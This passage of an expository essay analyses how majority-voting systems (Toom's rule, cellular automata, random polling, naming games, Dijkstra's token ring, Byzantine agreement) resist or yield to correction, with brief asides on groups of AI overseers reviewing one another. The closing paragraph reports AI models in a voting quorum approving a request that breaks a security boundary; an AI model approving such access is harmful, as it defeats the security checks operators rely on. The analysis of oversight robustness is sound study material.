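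Godrèche and Luck (2017), in *Generic phase coexistence in the totally asymmetric kinetic Ising model*, studied a model as close as possible to the ordinary Ising model. Without a field, the two have the same long-run statistics, so snapshots of them would look alike. They differ only in their dynamics, because each cell in Godrèche and Luck's model responds only to its northern and eastern neighbours. The researchers placed square islands in a grid of the opposite value at half the critical temperature and applied a field favouring the islands. The islands shrank more slowly as the field grew stronger, and stopped shrinking at a field of about 0.35. At that strength, a cell is about 1.85 times as likely to switch to the favoured value as it would be to switch away from it in the mirror-image situation. In the ordinary Ising model, a ratio of 1.01 would eventually overturn the disfavoured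 phase.

In their model, a cell responds to its northern neighbour but does not affect it in return. The parts of a system in thermal equilibrium always act on each other, so this one-way influence needs a supply of energy. Stahl, Lake and Khemani (2026), in *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics*, designed a magnet with two layers of cells, one in contact with a hot bath and the other with a cold one. In their simulations, the heat flow between the layers produced dynamics close to Toom's rule, and both phases survived a weak field. When the temperatures were equal, the model was an ordinary Ising magnet and lost this protection. For small temperature differences, the strongest field it could withstand grew in proportion to the difference.

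Fernández and Toom, in *Non-Gibbsianness of the invariant measures of non-reversible cellular automata*, studied Toom's rule with noise that only turns 0s into 1s. They proved that the probability of finding a disc of radius L filled with 1s falls exponentially with L, whereas in equilibrium it would fall exponentially with L². Large islands of 1s are therefore more common than they could be in any equilibrium system, but the rule removes them fast enough for the phase of 0s to survive.

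### Which votes withstand a bias

Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, made the half-turn condition from the previous section exact for rules in which each cell takes a vote among an odd number of cells in the three-by-three block around it. They call a rule a robust memory if it preserves both phases, over a range of noise strengths and biases, for a time that grows without limit as the grid gets larger. They proved that when all cells update at once, a voting rule of this kind is a robust memory if and only if no half turn maps the set of voters onto itself.

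A majority vote cannot move a straight boundary between 0s and 1s if a half turn leaves its set of voters unchanged. Suppose the 1s are to the west, the 0s are to the east, and the vote moves the boundary east. Rotating the picture by 180 degrees puts the 1s to the east and makes the boundary move west. The same vote must produce this movement, because the set of voters is unchanged. A majority vote also treats 0s and 1s alike, so they can be swapped, which restores the original boundary but leaves it moving west. It cannot move both ways, so it must stand still. The same holds for straight boundaries at any other angle, so only curvature can shrink an island. Large islands with gently curving edges never disappear, and under biased noise they grow.

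If no half turn maps the set of voters onto itself, some straight boundaries move. In their proof, Pajouheshgar and colleagues enclose an island in two diamonds of different orientation. The vote moves the diamonds at different velocities, so they eventually stop overlapping. Because the island must lie inside both, it has vanished by then. The result depends on the small neighbourhood. Pajouheshgar and colleagues give an example of five voters spread over a five-by-five block that lacks the symmetry but still fails to remove large squares.

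The rule they call A shows how little has to change. It differs from the five-cell vote only in replacing the cell's own vote with that of its northeastern neighbour, which breaks the symmetry and makes the rule an eroder. In simulations, it has the following thresholds, in the same measure of noise as above:

| Rule A | Unbiased noise | Fully biased noise |
|---|---|---|
| Common clock | 32% | 5% |
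| Random update times | 26% | 4% |

With a common clock, rule A tolerates nearly twice as much unbiased noise as Toom's rule but slightly less fully biased noise. A rule's tolerance of unbiased noise is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance of biased noise. Tolerance drops under bias partly because fully biased noise produces twice as many harmful failures at the same total strength. But the threshold for harmful failures alone is also lower, falling from 13 to 4 per cent when cells update at random times.

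An asymmetric neighbourhood is not enough without a majority vote. Godrèche and Luck mention a rule in which a cell responds only to its northern and eastern neighbours and is equally likely to take either value when they disagree. Under noise, this rule has only one phase, so it cannot store anything even without a bias.

### Corrections that the vote undoes

Suppose a grid under Toom's rule should hold 1s but is in the phase of 0s. At each step, an outside source picks cells at random and sets them to 1, after which they vote as before. These changes are always correct, and no other failures occur. They affect the grid in the same way as noise with q = 0 and a bias of 1. According to the last row of the table for Toom's rule, the wrong phase survives if the source reaches each cell in fewer than about 5.6 per cent of steps.

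In a grid of a million cells, a correction rate of 5 per cent sets 50,000 cells to the right value at each step. The vote undoes most of these corrections at the next step, because a corrected cell turns back to 0 if its northern and eastern neighbours are still 0. The source provides grounding, since it would set cells to 0 if 0 were the right value, but the grounding is too weak to overturn the wrong phase. Ordinary failures barely change this. If 1 per cent of cells also fail in each direction and corrections reach 4 per cent, then p is about 5 per cent and q is 1 per cent. The total noise is 6 per cent at a bias of 0.67, which is still inside the coexistence region.

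The timing of the corrections can matter more than their number. At 5 per cent per step, the source makes as many corrections in 20 steps as there are cells, and the grid stays wrong. If it made that many in a single step, one for each cell, the whole grid would be right, and Toom's rule would protect the right phase. Correcting a block of cells doesn't work unless the block is large compared with the grid, because the vote removes smaller blocks like any other island. Permanently holding some cells at the right value is a stronger intervention, as the previous section showed with the corner cell that could not return to 0.

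A rule with weaker repair is easier to correct. Under the five-cell vote, a pair of neighbouring 1s that appears beside the flat side of a large square of 1s can persist, because each has three votes: its own, the other's and that of the adjacent cell in the square. If a 0 at either end of the pair then turns into a 1, it also persists and lengthens the row. The row shortens only when a 1 at one of its ends turns into a 0. If corrections towards 1 are more frequent than failures towards 0, rows therefore tend to lengthen, and large squares of 1s grow. The right phase eventually takes over, although this may take very long if the bias is small. The same weakness would let a persistent bias towards 0 destroy a memory that correctly held 1s. Toom's rule resists corrections because it guards against this kind of damage.

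If a human reviewer reset a random few per cent of AI overseers at a time, and the overseers then went back to following the majority of their neighbours, the reviewer would be in the same position as the outside source. The 5.6 per cent figure would not carry over, because it depends on the grid and the rule.

### Finite grids and rules that favour one phase

A finite grid eventually leaves the wrong phase. If corrections or failures favour the right value, the right phase also lasts longer than the wrong one, so the grid will be right most of the time in the very long run. But as long as the noise is inside the coexistence region, the wait for the first change grows exponentially with the grid's side length. Pajouheshgar and colleagues estimated the chance that an L-by-L grid changes phase within about 5L updates per cell. For another of their rules, C, this chance is roughly proportional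 to (T/T*)^(2.6L) under fully biased noise in the direction they simulated, where T* is the threshold. At half the threshold, a ten-by-ten grid would have about a 1 in 67 million chance of changing phase in that time, up to a constant factor.

Outside the coexistence region, increasing the size of the grid eventually shortens the lifetime of the disfavoured phase. Ray and colleagues found this for the sweep rule, a generalisation of Toom's rule, under noise with a bias of 0.75 that slightly exceeded the threshold. The lifetime at first increased with the side of the grid, but decreased beyond a certain size, probably because a larger grid has more places where an island of the favoured value can grow large enough to take over. A correction rate just above the threshold may therefore work sooner on a large system than on a medium-sized one.

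Equal protection depends on the rule treating 0 and 1 alike, which not all robust memories do. Pajouheshgar and colleagues searched for new rules by training small neural networks to remove large islands under noise of varying bias, then turned each network into an ordinary rule for two-valued cells. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories, and none of those rules treated the two values alike. In one of them, Rule C, with random update times, the phase of 0s withstands noise that produces only 1s up to a strength of about 8 per cent, while the phase of 1s withstands the opposite noise up to about 10 per cent. A designer who knew that the memory should hold 1s could use this difference, but the same rule would protect the wrong phase better if the memory should hold 0s.

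The imbalance can be large enough to eliminate one phase. Under D, another of the learned rules, small islands of 0s in a grid of 1s can last forever without noise. Under unbiased noise, these islands join up, and the grid ends up mostly 0 even if it started with only 1s. Both phases are stable only if the noise modestly favours 1s and its total strength is in an intermediate range.

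## Majority voting among random peers, and how many anchors overturn it

On a grid, the result of a vote depends on which cells are neighbours. In a well-mixed group, each member polls others at random, so the result depends only on how many members hold each value. One short equation describes what happens and gives the number of anchors needed to overturn a wrong consensus.

### Von Neumann's restoring organ

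In von Neumann's repeated vote, the final answer cannot be more reliable than the device that produces it. His lectures describing that vote, published in 1956, also offer a way around this limit. Each message travels on a bundle of many wires instead of a single one. The message is 1 if nearly all the wires carry a pulse and 0 if almost none do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

Computing with bundles multiplies errors. Suppose a circuit takes the majority of three bundles of five wires by combining their first wires, then their second wires, and so on. Two of the bundles carry a 1, but each has one dead wire, and the third bundle carries a 0. If the dead wires are in different positions, only three of the five output wires carry a 1. The share of wrong wires has doubled from one in five to two in five, and a few more operations could make the message unreadable.

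Von Neumann therefore added a second kind of component, the restoring organ, which only cleans up a bundle. It groups the wires in threes and takes a majority vote in each group. It then copies each result onto three wires, which keeps the bundle the same width. Those three wires always agree, so another vote among them would change nothing. The organ scrambles the order of the wires before the next vote so that each new group combines wires from different places.

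If a share α of the wires carries a pulse, the share after the vote is about 3α² − 2α³. The organ reduces the share of deviating wires most when that share is 21.2 per cent, lowering it to 11.6 per cent. Because a bundle must be able to carry either message, the organ pushes it towards whichever value most of its wires already hold.

### Polls of three

The same arithmetic describes a large group whose members each poll three random members in every round and adopt the majority value. Let x be the share of members that are right. A member becomes right if at least two of the three it polls are right, so the share of right members in the next round is

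x′ = 3x² − 2x³.

The share stays the same if x′ = x, which happens at 0, ½ and 1. The change in one round is

x′ − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

which is positive above one half and negative below it. One half is therefore the tipping point. A group that starts above it ends up entirely right, and a group that starts below it ends up entirely wrong.

The physicist Serge Galam has used this equation to model public debate, with people repeatedly meeting in random groups of three and adopting their group's majority view. In an example from *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007), an opinion that starts with 45 per cent support falls to 43, 39, 34, 26, 17, 8 and 2 per cent in successive rounds and then disappears.

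If members poll an even number of others, the result depends on how they break ties. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) notes that breaking ties by a shared prejudice moves the tipping point far from one half. For example, in polls of four where every tie goes to the same value, that value takes over from any starting share above about 23 per cent. Such a prejudice biases the group without grounding it. If members break ties by tossing a coin instead, a poll of four has exactly the same effect as a poll of three.

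In a version with mistakes, each member takes the opposite value with probability e after voting, as von Neumann's voting devices do. When the share of members who are right is near one half, the vote multiplies its distance from one half by 1.5, and the mistakes multiply that distance by 1 − 2e. If e is below 1/6, the product of these factors is greater than 1, so the group moves away from one half towards one of two phases. The phases get closer together as e rises. At e = 10 per cent, about 85 per cent of members are right in the right phase and about 15 per cent in the wrong phase. At e = 1/6, both phases reach one half and disappear.

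### How many anchors it takes

Suppose that a share r of the members are anchors, which are always right, and that the others poll three random members of the whole group, anchors included. Without mistakes, the shares that no longer change are the solutions of

x = r + (1 − r)(3x² − 2x³).

The equation is easier to solve for the share of wrong members, y = 1 − x. Only non-anchors can be wrong, and each of them is wrong if at least two of the three members it polls are wrong, so

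y = (1 − r)(3y² − 2y³).

One solution is y = 0, where everyone is right. Dividing by y gives the condition for the others:

1/(1 − r) = 3y − 2y².

The right-hand side has a maximum of 9/8, at y = ¾. The left-hand side is below 9/8 only if r, the share of anchors, is below 1/9. In that case there are two more solutions. The one with the larger y is the wrong phase, and the other is the tipping point. Above 1/9, neither solution exists, and the group becomes right from any starting state.

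| Share of anchors | Right members in the wrong phase | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 49.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 44.0% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

At 5 per cent, anchors have very little effect. In the wrong phase, 6 per cent of members are right, but 5 of those 6 points are the anchors themselves, who have won over only about one in a hundred of the others. They do lower the tipping point to 44 per cent, so a group already close to an even split would become right. At 11 per cent, most of the group is still wrong, but a slightly larger share of anchors makes the whole group right. Symmetric mistakes make the two phases merge gradually, whereas anchors make the wrong phase vanish suddenly, so someone adding anchors one at a time would get little warning.

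The equation is the same if an outside source resets a random share r of the members to the right value after each vote. A member is right if the source has just reset it, with probability r, or if it was not reset and the poll came out right. In a large, well-mixed group, the threshold is therefore the same whether the anchors stay fixed or the source chooses new ones each round.

The threshold of 1/9 is also a theorem. In *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models*, Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues (2020) studied an outside agent that resets members in this way to overturn a consensus. They proved that above the threshold, the consensus falls within a number of rounds that does not grow with the size of the group. Below it, the consensus almost certainly survives for longer than any fixed power of the group's size. The result holds even if members cannot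 poll everyone, as long as each member's number of possible contacts grows faster than the logarithm of the group's size.

Cruciani and colleagues also considered an agent that changes the messages between members instead of the members themselves. If the agent is correcting errors, a member that polls a wrong peer receives the right value with probability r. The threshold is again 1/9, but since each member receives three messages per round, the agent has to intervene in three times as many places.

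### Speed, timing and mistakes

Correction is slow just above the threshold. If only the anchors are right at first, iterating the equation gives a correct majority after 25 rounds with 12 per cent anchors, and after 4 rounds with 20 per cent.

As on a grid, correcting many members at once can take far fewer corrections in total than correcting a smaller share every round. If the source corrects 51 per cent of a wrong group at once and then stops, majority voting corrects the remaining members. At 12 per cent per round, the source makes about three corrections for each member of the group before most members are right. At 11 per cent, a large group would stay wrong however long the source continued. The source can stop once more than half of the members are right, but if it stops earlier, the group returns to the wrong phase.

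A source also needs to reset fewer members per round if it acts before a consensus has formed. If 55 per cent of the members are wrong at the start, resetting more than about 4.3 per cent per round is enough. The required share rises with the starting share of wrong members until three quarters are wrong at the start, and stays at 1/9 above that.

Ordinary mistakes also reduce the share of anchors needed to eliminate the wrong phase. If non-anchors take the opposite value by mistake 5 per cent of the time, that share is only about 7.4 per cent. The mistakes favour neither value, but when most of the group is wrong, they turn more wrong members right than right members wrong.

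### Stronger repair makes errors harder to correct

A larger poll gives a more reliable picture of what the group thinks, which makes repair stronger. The next table shows how poll size affects the number of anchors needed to overturn the wrong phase. The middle column gives the share of deviating members that remain after one vote if 10 per cent deviated before it. The last column gives the share of anchors above which the wrong phase disappears, calculated as for polls of three.

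| Members polled | Deviating members after one vote | Anchor threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 16.5% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 19.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 24.2% |
| 101 | practically none | about 39% |
| The whole group | none | 50% |

Polling more peers strengthens repair, but it also makes a wrong consensus harder to overturn. Cruciani and colleagues prove that the share of anchors needed to overturn it rises with each step from one odd number of peers polled to the next, and approaches one half. If every member polls the whole group, the anchors must be a majority.

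In the first row, each member copies one randomly chosen peer. This is the voter model, which mathematicians introduced in the 1970s. If r is the share of anchors, each round multiplies the share of wrong members by 1 − r, so even a few anchors eventually prevail. With 1 per cent anchors, the wrong share halves about every 69 rounds. Without anchors, the voter model does not repair errors, because the average share of right members stays the same. Random fluctuations eventually make everyone in a finite group right or everyone wrong. If all members have the same number of contacts, the chance that the group ends up right equals the share of members who were right at the start.

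A consensus is also harder to overturn when members count their own votes. In the model of Galam and Jacobs, each person belongs to the group of three whose majority they adopt. Someone who is wrong therefore changes only if both of the others are right, whereas two out of three would be enough in a poll of outsiders. Overturning the consensus then requires a share of anchors, which Galam and Jacobs call inflexibles, above 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2 per cent. Change is again slow just above this threshold. With 20 per cent inflexibles and no other supporters, an opinion takes 15 rounds to gain a majority.

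### Random peers compared with fixed neighbours

The threshold of 16.5 per cent for polls of five random peers is much higher than for a comparable vote on a grid. Rule A from the previous section also takes the majority of five cells, but its wrong phase survives only if the source resets fewer than about 5 per cent of cells per step. Toom's rule, which polls three cells on a grid, has a threshold of about 5.6 per cent, roughly half the 11.1 per cent for polls of three random peers.

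The well-mixed equation assumes that every poll is a fair sample of the whole group. On a grid, corrected cells are sometimes close together by chance and can give one another a local majority, even though right cells are rare overall. Because the same cells keep polling each other, such a patch can last for some time and make neighbouring cells right too. In a well-mixed group, members poll different peers each round, so no lasting patch forms.

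The equation also does not account for the layout of a neighbourhood. It gives the same threshold of 16.5 per cent for rule A and for the symmetric five-cell vote, because both count five votes. But on a large grid with the symmetric vote, any steady correction, however weak, eventually eliminates the wrong phase. The correction rate needed to overturn a wrong majority under five-vote rules can therefore be 16.5 per cent, 5 per cent or arbitrarily small, depending on whom each member polls.

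Pajouheshgar and colleagues found a similar gap without bias. The well-mixed calculation, which physicists call mean-field theory, predicts that rule A keeps both phases up to a noise level of 7/15, or 47 per cent, but the limit in their simulations was at most 32 per cent. They explain that a theory that neglects fluctuations should be expected to exaggerate a system's tendency towards order. But for three of the rules they discovered, which are not majority votes, the theory predicts a single phase at every noise level, while the grid keeps two in simulations.

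How well the equation describes AI overseers would therefore depend on how a company assigned them to review one another. If the company drew the reviewers for each case at random from a large pool, the group would be close to well-mixed. If the same few overseers always reviewed each other's work, the group would be more like a grid, and its threshold could be much lower.

### Zealots in the voter model

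Researchers who study how opinions spread use terms such as zealots, inflexibles and committed agents for members who do not yield to the majority. *Opinion dynamics*, a 2025 review, traces the idea to work by Galam and the psychologist Serge Moscovici in 1991. In these models, a zealot is defined only by favouring one opinion, whether right or wrong, so it is not necessarily an anchor.

Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, modelled voters on an infinite lattice who copy randomly chosen neighbours. One voter, the zealot, also tends to return to a favourite opinion on its own. On a line or a two-dimensional grid, the zealot eventually wins over every voter. In three or more dimensions it does not, and its influence on the average opinion of distant voters declines with distance. In three dimensions, doubling the distance halves this influence.

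Every opinion in the voter model is a copy, so one can trace it back from voter to voter. The path is a random walk. In one or two dimensions, a random walk is certain to reach any given point eventually, including the zealot's. In three dimensions, it may never get there.

Even where the zealot is certain to win, the process can be extremely slow. On a line, the gap between a voter's average opinion and the zealot's opinion halves each time the elapsed time quadruples. On a two-dimensional grid, the gap is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the elapsed time, so the gap that remains after a million steps does not halve until about the trillionth step.

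*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) reports that when there are zealots on both sides, even a small number of them prevents a population from ever reaching consensus. So even slight opposition keeps the voter model from staying permanently in a right state, as well as a wrong one.

### A committed tenth

In models where people tend to keep an established opinion, a minority must reach a certain size to prevail. The best-known estimate of that size comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), which uses a version of the naming game, a model originally used to study how a population settles on a common word. Each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of their opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep it and drop any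 other. If not, the listener adds it to the one they have. People therefore accept a new opinion alongside the old one before they drop the old one.

Xie and colleagues started with everyone holding B except for a committed minority, which held A and never changed. In a large population where anyone can talk to anyone, they found a threshold when the committed share is about 9.8 per cent, usually rounded to 10. About 65 per cent of the population continues to hold only B just below the threshold, but none does just above it. The time until everyone holds A grows exponentially with population size below the threshold but only logarithmically above it. Simulations of sparser networks, where each person talks to only a few others, gave similar results, although the time to consensus began to drop at a slightly smaller committed share.

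The figure is close to the 1/9 for polls of three, but the rules differ, and small changes to the naming game shift its threshold considerably. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) finds a threshold of about 7 per cent if only the listener updates after each conversation. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) cites thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent when people differ in how committed they are.

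Conversations in groups can lower the threshold much further. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) reports a simulation in which one committed person in a population of 327, or 0.3 per cent, overturned an established name. The simulation used a real pattern of social contacts, and its members did not always accept a name their group could have agreed on. These failures to agree weaken the process that keeps everyone on the old name, much as a smaller poll does in the voting model.

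### An experiment with human groups

Observations of real societies have not settled the question either. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) lists estimates of the critical share from 3.5 to 40 per cent. This range is hard to narrow by observation because nobody can vary the size of a real minority while keeping everything else the same.

Centola, Becker and colleagues did this in the laboratory in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own choices, their partners' choices and their own earnings, and did not know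 how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates, who used the same new name in every round regardless of what their partners did. Each of the five trials had two groups, one with less than 25 per cent confederates and one with between 25 and 31 per cent. In all five groups with fewer confederates, the old name survived. A few participants switched but later switched back, and in the final round an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name. In all five groups with more confederates, most of the ordinary participants adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. In one trial, the two groups differed by a single confederate.

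Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of this size with a simple model. Each simulated person remembers their last M encounters and chooses the name that would have earned the most in them. With only two names in use, this is the name that most of the last M partners used. The memory works like a poll of M random members, except that the answers come from successive rounds instead of a single one. Memories of 9 to 13 encounters best described the participants' choices, correctly predicting 80 per cent of them. With a memory of 12, the model's threshold approaches 24.3 per cent in large populations.

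The voting model gives almost the same number. If coin tosses settle ties, a poll of 12 is equivalent to a poll of 11, for which the table gives an anchor threshold of 24.2 per cent. The threshold rises with poll size, just as Centola and colleagues found that the critical minority grows with memory length. That minority stays well below half even for memories of more than 100 encounters, and the voting threshold for polls of 101 is about 39 per cent.

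Despite this agreement, Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal, and ten groups of at most 30 people can locate it only roughly. The payments also gave participants a strong reason to match their partners but no reason to prefer any particular name. People attached to an existing convention may resist more, though the critical minority became only marginally larger when the researchers built a preference for the established name into their model. Their results still contradict the 10 per cent threshold from the naming game, at least for this kind of task.

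### Wrong anchors

The confederates in this experiment were not anchors in the sense of grounding, because no name for a face is right. They would have had the same effect with any other name. The same is true of the voting model. If a share r of the members are always wrong, the share y of wrong members in the next round is

y′ = r + (1 − r)(3y² − 2y³),

which is the earlier equation with right and wrong exchanged. With 5 per cent wrong anchors, a right consensus survives with about 94 per cent of members right. With more than 1/9, it collapses, even if every other member was right at the start and follows the rule perfectly.

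Cruciani and colleagues treat the agent in their model as an adversary, and the threshold for overturning a consensus as a measure of its robustness. Centola and colleagues point out that governments and organisations can place confederates in online communities to influence members' beliefs. A larger poll protects a group against such infiltration, but it makes a wrong consensus more resistant to honest correction by the same amount.

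When there are anchors on both sides, a small difference in their numbers can decide the outcome. Galam and Jacobs calculated several cases for groups of three in which members count their own vote. If 15 per cent of the population is permanently wrong and 17 per cent permanently right, both phases survive, at about 22 and 82 per cent right, with a tipping point at 47 per cent. The wrong phase disappears if the permanently right share exceeds about 20.5 per cent, which is only about 3 points more than it would take without any opposition. If the two sides are equally strong and each makes up more than a quarter of the population, it settles at an even split from any starting state.

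## Systems that return to a designated state from any start

A system that reached the right state from any start would have no wrong phase to protect. Such systems exist, but they work only when someone can specify the right state in advance. Part of the confusion comes from the word "self-correcting", which can describe three different behaviours:

- A system keeps its starting state if at least two starts lead to different behaviour however long it runs. Toom's rule does this on an infinite grid under weak noise.
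- A system forgets its starting state if the probabilities of its later states approach the same limits from every start. This is what ergodic means.
- A system returns to a designated state if someone has specified a set of legitimate states in advance, and the system reaches one of them from every start in a finite number of steps and then stays among them.

### Forgetting a wrong start

In a row of cells where each cell takes the majority vote of itself and its left and right neighbours, noise moves the ends of runs at random. This eventually erases the starting state, and the long-run state depends on the noise. Suppose that after each vote, 2 per cent of the cells that should be 0 turn into 1s, and 1 per cent of the cells that should be 1 turn into 0s. A boundary between a run of 0s and a run of 1s then moves into the 0s about twice as often as into the 1s, so runs of 1s spread. New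 runs of 0s appear whenever two neighbouring 1s turn into 0s at once, but most soon disappear. By a rough calculation, about 97 per cent of the cells are 1s in the long run, whether the row started with only 0s or only 1s.

This counts as recovery only if 1 happens to be the right value. Swapping the two failure rates would leave about 97 per cent of the cells at 0, and equal rates would leave half at each value.

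According to Gács, Lawrence Gray proved rigorously that such a row eventually loses all information about its starting state. But *Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise* (2017) credits Gray only with outlining a proof for weak, symmetric noise, and lists the question as open for one-dimensional majority rules in general.

Strong enough noise makes any cellular automaton eventually lose all information about its starting state. Ponselet cites a theorem that this happens when, at every update, each of a cell's two possible values has a large enough probability, whatever the values of its neighbours. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) constructs an automaton that switches between keeping and losing this information more than once as the noise increases, so a single noise level does not always separate the two behaviours.

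### A rule that favours one value

Suppose a cell takes the value 1 only if it and its right-hand neighbour both hold 1. A run of 1s then loses its last cell at every step, while a 0 spreads to the left. On a ring of six cells, where the last cell's right-hand neighbour is the first, a single 0 is enough to remove all the 1s:

```
step 0     1 1 1 0 1 1
step 1     1 1 0 0 1 1
step 2     1 0 0 0 1 1
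step 3     0 0 0 0 1 1
step 4     0 0 0 0 1 0
step 5     0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A majority vote would have removed the 0 instead. If the designer knows that the cells should hold 0, the rule that spreads 0s can recover even when only one cell in a million is right. It fails only when every cell in the ring starts at 1, and even then it recovers if noise occasionally turns a 1 into a 0. If the cells should hold 1, the rule is useless as a memory, because a single cell flipping to 0 destroys the stored value.

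The Stavskaya model, which Stavskaya and Piatetski-Shapiro introduced in 1968, adds one-sided noise to this rule. Gács describes it as the spread of a disease. A healthy cell catches the disease if its right-hand neighbour is sick, and every sick cell then recovers with probability ε. The disease spreads to the left, as the 0s did above. If all the cells are healthy, they stay healthy forever, because a cell can only catch the disease from a sick neighbour.

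The system never leaves the healthy state, but it doesn't always reach it. On an infinite row that starts entirely sick, the disease dies out if ε is above a critical value. Shnirman and Toom proved independently in 1968 that below that value, some share of the cells remains sick for ever. In Toom's proof, a cell is sick only if a path of infection leads back from it to the start without meeting a recovery. When recoveries are rare, they seldom block every path. On a finite ring, all the sick cells will eventually recover at the same step by chance, but the wait can be very long. A system that returns to a designated state must therefore both stay in that state once there and reach it from every other state.

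### Dijkstra's token ring

*Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974), by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, describes a network of machines that can each read only their neighbours' states and may start in any combination of states. Dijkstra called the network self-stabilizing if it always reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever order the machines move in, and if every move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. In the earlier designs he knew of, a network that had entered an illegitimate state "could —and usually did!— remain so forever".

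His example concerns machines that take turns, for instance in using a shared printer. Permission to act is now usually known as a token, and a state is legitimate if exactly one machine has the token. Take four machines in a ring, numbered 0 to 3, each storing a number from 0 to 3. They follow two rules:

- Machine 0 has a token if its number equals machine 3's. When it moves, it adds 1 to its number, going from 3 back to 0.
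- Any other machine has a token if its number differs from that of the machine before it. When it moves, it copies that number.

Suppose a fault has left the machines with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 0, so that all four have a token. One possible sequence of moves is:

| Move | Numbers stored | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 1 2 0 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 0 1 2 2 | 1 and 2 |
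| Machine 2 copies | 0 1 1 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 0 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Machine 1 copies | 0 0 1 1 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies | 0 0 0 1 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 |

After three moves, only one token is left, and it then travels round the ring. There is always at least one token, because if machines 1 to 3 have none, all four numbers are equal and machine 0 has one. The number of tokens never rises, because a machine that moves loses its token and can pass one only to the next machine.

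Dijkstra proved that the extra tokens always disappear in an earlier draft, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973). A simplified version of the argument starts with machines 1 to 3, which hold at most three of the four possible numbers. Only machine 0 creates new numbers, so it eventually reaches one that none of the others holds. It can't move again until machine 3 holds that number too, and by then machines 1 and 2 must have copied it. At that point all four machines hold the same number, and only machine 0 has a token.

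Machine 0 has to follow a different rule from the others. Suppose all four machines followed the same rule and started with the numbers 0, 1, 0 and 1. If opposite machines always moved one straight after the other, they would be in identical states after every pair of moves. Tokens would then always come in pairs, and the ring would never settle on a single token. Dijkstra's algorithm removes this symmetry by giving one machine a different rule, much as a rule that favours 0s removes the symmetry between 0 and 1.

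The ring recovers from any fault in the stored numbers, but Dijkstra assumes the program is intact. If a fault also made machine 0 copy its neighbour like the others, all the machines would stop permanently once their numbers agreed. The requirement of one token is also unusually easy to build into a program because it concerns only how the machines' numbers relate to one another. To restore a particular stored value, the program would have to contain that value, and if a programmer had entered the wrong one, the ring would restore it from any start.

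### Agreement among honest members

Often, nobody knows the right answer when writing the program, and the members have to work it out from what they observe. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how they can do this when some of them are faulty and send different messages to different members. They describe a group of generals who must decide whether to attack a city, although some of them may be traitors. A commander who sends an order to the others should achieve two things:

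- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

If messages can be altered when passed on, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. To reach a joint decision, the generals take turns as commander, each reporting an opinion in this way, and everyone follows the majority of the four reports.

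Suppose fog hides the city's reinforcements. Three loyal generals see a weak garrison and favour an attack, which would be a disaster. The traitor tells two of them "retreat" and the third "attack". After comparing messages, all three record the traitor's opinion as "retreat". Each now has three votes for attack and one for retreat, so they attack together. The procedure has worked as intended, even though the decision is wrong.

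Such a decision must meet two requirements, which researchers call agreement and validity. Agreement means that no two honest members decide differently. Validity requires the decision to depend on what they proposed. In the usual version of validity, which *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (2021) calls strong unanimity, if all honest members propose the same value, they must decide on it. The three generals met both requirements, and once all three had proposed an attack, strong unanimity did not allow them to retreat.

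Lamport and colleagues' broader aim was to keep a few traitors from causing a bad plan. Because a bad plan is hard to define precisely, they did not define one and used a majority vote instead. They argued that traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This makes the loyal generals' opinions the standard for judging a plan. They acknowledged that a faulty input device may give computers meaningless values, and that their method can then only make all processors use the same value.

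Stricter forms of validity are still defined in terms of the inputs. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) notes that honest thermometers never agree exactly, so strong unanimity would let the group adopt a temperature proposed by a corrupted member. A stricter condition, convex validity, requires the result to lie within the range of the honest readings. But if all the honest thermometers are in the sun, the result will be too high.

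Under external validity, by contrast, members accept a value only if it passes a test supplied from outside, such as a check that a payment doesn't exceed the account's balance. This can provide grounding if the test depends on what is right. *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* describes the test as one each member can compute locally.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers what happens when AI models have to judge whether a value is acceptable because no simple test exists. In its example, several models review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. They all follow the voting protocol and approve the request, although it breaks a security boundary. He and Yu call such models honest only in the sense that they follow the protocol, and count their wrong judgements separately from those of traitors.

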